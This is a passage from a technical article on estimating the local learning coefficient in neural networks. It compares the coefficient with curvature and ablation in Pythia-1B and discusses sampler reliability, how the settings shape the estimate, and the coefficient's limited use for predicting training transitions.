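Another measure records how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down by a tiny amount. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, overall curvature had almost no association left (0.07). The result is useful but not surprising, because ablation also scales the output, to zero, and it isn't much evidence for singular learning theory.

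### Redundant heads and ordinary text

Measuring components one at a time can miss a mechanism that several of them share. Removing a single head in layer 0 did little harm, but removing all eight did much more harm than expected from the individual effects. Changes in the sum of the heads' curvatures correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

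Ji and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output of $a + b - ab$, where both parts start at 1. Setting either part to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to zero. As long as $b = 1$, the output doesn't depend on $a$, so $a$ has an LLC of zero by itself. Neither part would seem to matter under single ablation or a component-by-component LLC.

They also tested a measure of how two components affect each other's influence on the predictions, to see whether it tracked the extra effect of removing both. The median correlation over time was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for matched pairs of other components. The result is in the expected direction but too weak to identify individual interactions.

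At the final checkpoint, they compared an LLC estimate from sampling with the effect of removing each of the 144 components. The rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic bracket strings but only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. They note that they hadn't identified the circuit on natural text, but this doesn't explain the drop, because the correlation doesn't use the circuit. Noise may be part of the reason, because natural examples were scarce. A related experiment had 187 natural positions to score, compared with 11,882 synthetic ones. Until someone repeats the test with more natural text, the agreement on synthetic strings is weak support for using the LLC on ordinary language.

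### What the LLC adds to curvature

In theory, the LLC captures what curvature misses, such as directions in which the loss rises only as $w^4$. But in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that within the region where predictions stay intact, effects beyond curvature typically made up only 0.03% of the LLC estimate, even at the lowest cutoff where they measured these effects. The full list of curvatures was therefore nearly enough to calculate the estimate.

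This means the LLC's theoretical advantage had almost no effect at the scale the researchers could measure. It doesn't refute the theory, which concerns the limit of ever smaller tolerances.

A single measure of overall curvature is still a poor substitute for the LLC. It missed most of the stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found in their regression model. Cullen and colleagues also compared the LLC with overall curvature in networks that learned modular addition with $P = 53$, averaging over 100 seeds. Both measures peaked before the jump in test accuracy and fell as the networks generalized. After accuracy leveled off, the LLC continued to fall while curvature began to rise.

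They suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making the remaining directions steeper. For example, if 50 directions with curvature 3 replace 100 directions with curvature 1, total curvature rises from 100 to 150, while an LLC estimate with a very low cutoff falls from about 50 to 25. The network may have kept changing after its behavior settled, but they didn't trace any components to see what changed.

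### Samplers that leave the solution

Most published LLC estimates come from SGLD, which samples nearby weights by adding noise to gradient steps. When Ji and colleagues ran it on Pythia-1B with standard settings, it moved individual weights by several times their typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer nearby. When they pulled the samples toward the trained weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended almost entirely on the pull rather than the loss, and so gave almost no information about the LLC.

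The sampling runs also hadn't settled. In 90.5% of them, the average loss was higher in the second half of the saved samples than in the first. The ranking of the components is more trustworthy than the values, because using only the saved samples instead of all steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the order (the median rank correlation between the two versions was 0.994).

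The SGLD estimates did rise along with one part of the skill. Over training, their median correlation with how well a probe could read the distance to the last open bracket was 0.71, but for changes between neighboring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.05. Two quantities that both rise during training can easily have a high correlation, so the 0.71 is weak evidence of when the model learned to track the distance.

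*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why theory gives little assurance that SGLD samples correctly. The proofs generally assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly away from the solution. For a loss of $w^4$, however, the gradient is $4w^3$, and a step of size $h$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4hw^2$. With $h = 0.005$, any weight larger than 10 in absolute value overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side, and the sampler diverges. Deep linear networks have the same problem, because with $N$ layers their loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$.

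Deep linear networks are nevertheless useful for testing samplers, because recent theorems give their exact LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size. Plain SGLD was accurate only in a narrow range of step sizes, and a significant share of its runs in that range diverged. Two samplers that adjust the step separately for each weight, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range. They also more often ranked networks correctly by LLC, which matters most for tracking changes during training.

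On a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate LLC estimates without obvious warning. The RMSProp version clearly failed when its step size was too large, which makes it easier to tune and is a good reason to prefer it where the true LLC is unknown.

In the benchmark, SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. If training moves from a typical solution to a very degenerate one between two checkpoints, the measured fall in the LLC will therefore be larger than the real one. The two adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC at typical solutions.

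Good results on this benchmark don't guarantee good results on transformers. Linear networks have only some kinds of degeneracy, and the samplers started from exact optima, whereas checkpoints during training are rarely exact optima.

### How the settings affect the estimate

The estimate would depend on its settings even with perfect sampling. In theory, the count should level off once the cutoff is low enough to include every constrained direction, but in Pythia-1B it never did. Over part of the range, each tenfold reduction in the cutoff roughly quadrupled the count, and further reductions increased it even faster. Since the cutoff is $\gamma/(n\beta)$, making the pull ten times weaker could quadruple the count for the same component at the same checkpoint. The number of constrained directions therefore has no single value here, and estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings.

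These finite measurements also depend on the units, although the true LLC doesn't. When Ji and colleagues measured changes relative to the final size of the weights, one of the layer 7 heads that find the type of bracket to close had an overall curvature of 0.045 at the start of training and 0.050 at the end, so it seemed to have hardly changed. When they used the size of the weights at each checkpoint instead, its curvature rose from 0.002 to 0.050, so it seemed to have become 25 times as constrained.

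Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, raises the more basic problem that the LLC is a property of minima, while the plateaus of a deep linear network are near saddle points. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions, so the volume of weights whose loss is no more than a small tolerance above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem and suggests counting only weights whose loss is close to the saddle's, whether above or below it.

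Measuring divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions avoids this difficulty, but it can show only how sensitive those predictions are to changes in the weights, not how close the model is to making better ones.

### Searching without a known mechanism

The best argument for the LLC is that researchers don't have to guess what to look for. Finding the bracket circuit took many kinds of intervention, even though the work covered only one task and mostly one checkpoint. Researchers can estimate the LLC automatically for any component or for the whole model, then use the results to decide which checkpoints to study more closely. Levine describes the validation of this approach as preliminary, but notes that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

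This advantage is smaller than it sounds for single components, because Ji and colleagues also automated the ablations and ran them for the same 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint. Ablation needs only the model's outputs, while measuring curvature requires many additional gradient calculations. Curvature and the count do avoid the arbitrary choice of whether to replace a component's output with zero or with its average. The case is stronger for the whole-model LLC, because you can't ablate an entire model to find out when it changed.

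Using the LLC to predict a transition before it happens would be even more valuable. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. The Pythia-1B study is retrospective too. Its main comparison is between changes over the same interval, so even a perfect correlation would give no advance warning.

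Some forecasts have come from methods that don't use the LLC. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, Snell's team could use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This method predicts which models will have the ability, not when it will appear in a given training run.

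To test the LLC as a warning signal, researchers would have to fix the sampler's settings and an alarm threshold before training, then count both the transitions detected and the false alarms. In Pythia-1B, overall curvature fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rose again late, following a similar path in most components. A simple threshold on overall curvature would probably have triggered alarms throughout the model at about the same time, while bracket matching was improving only gradually.
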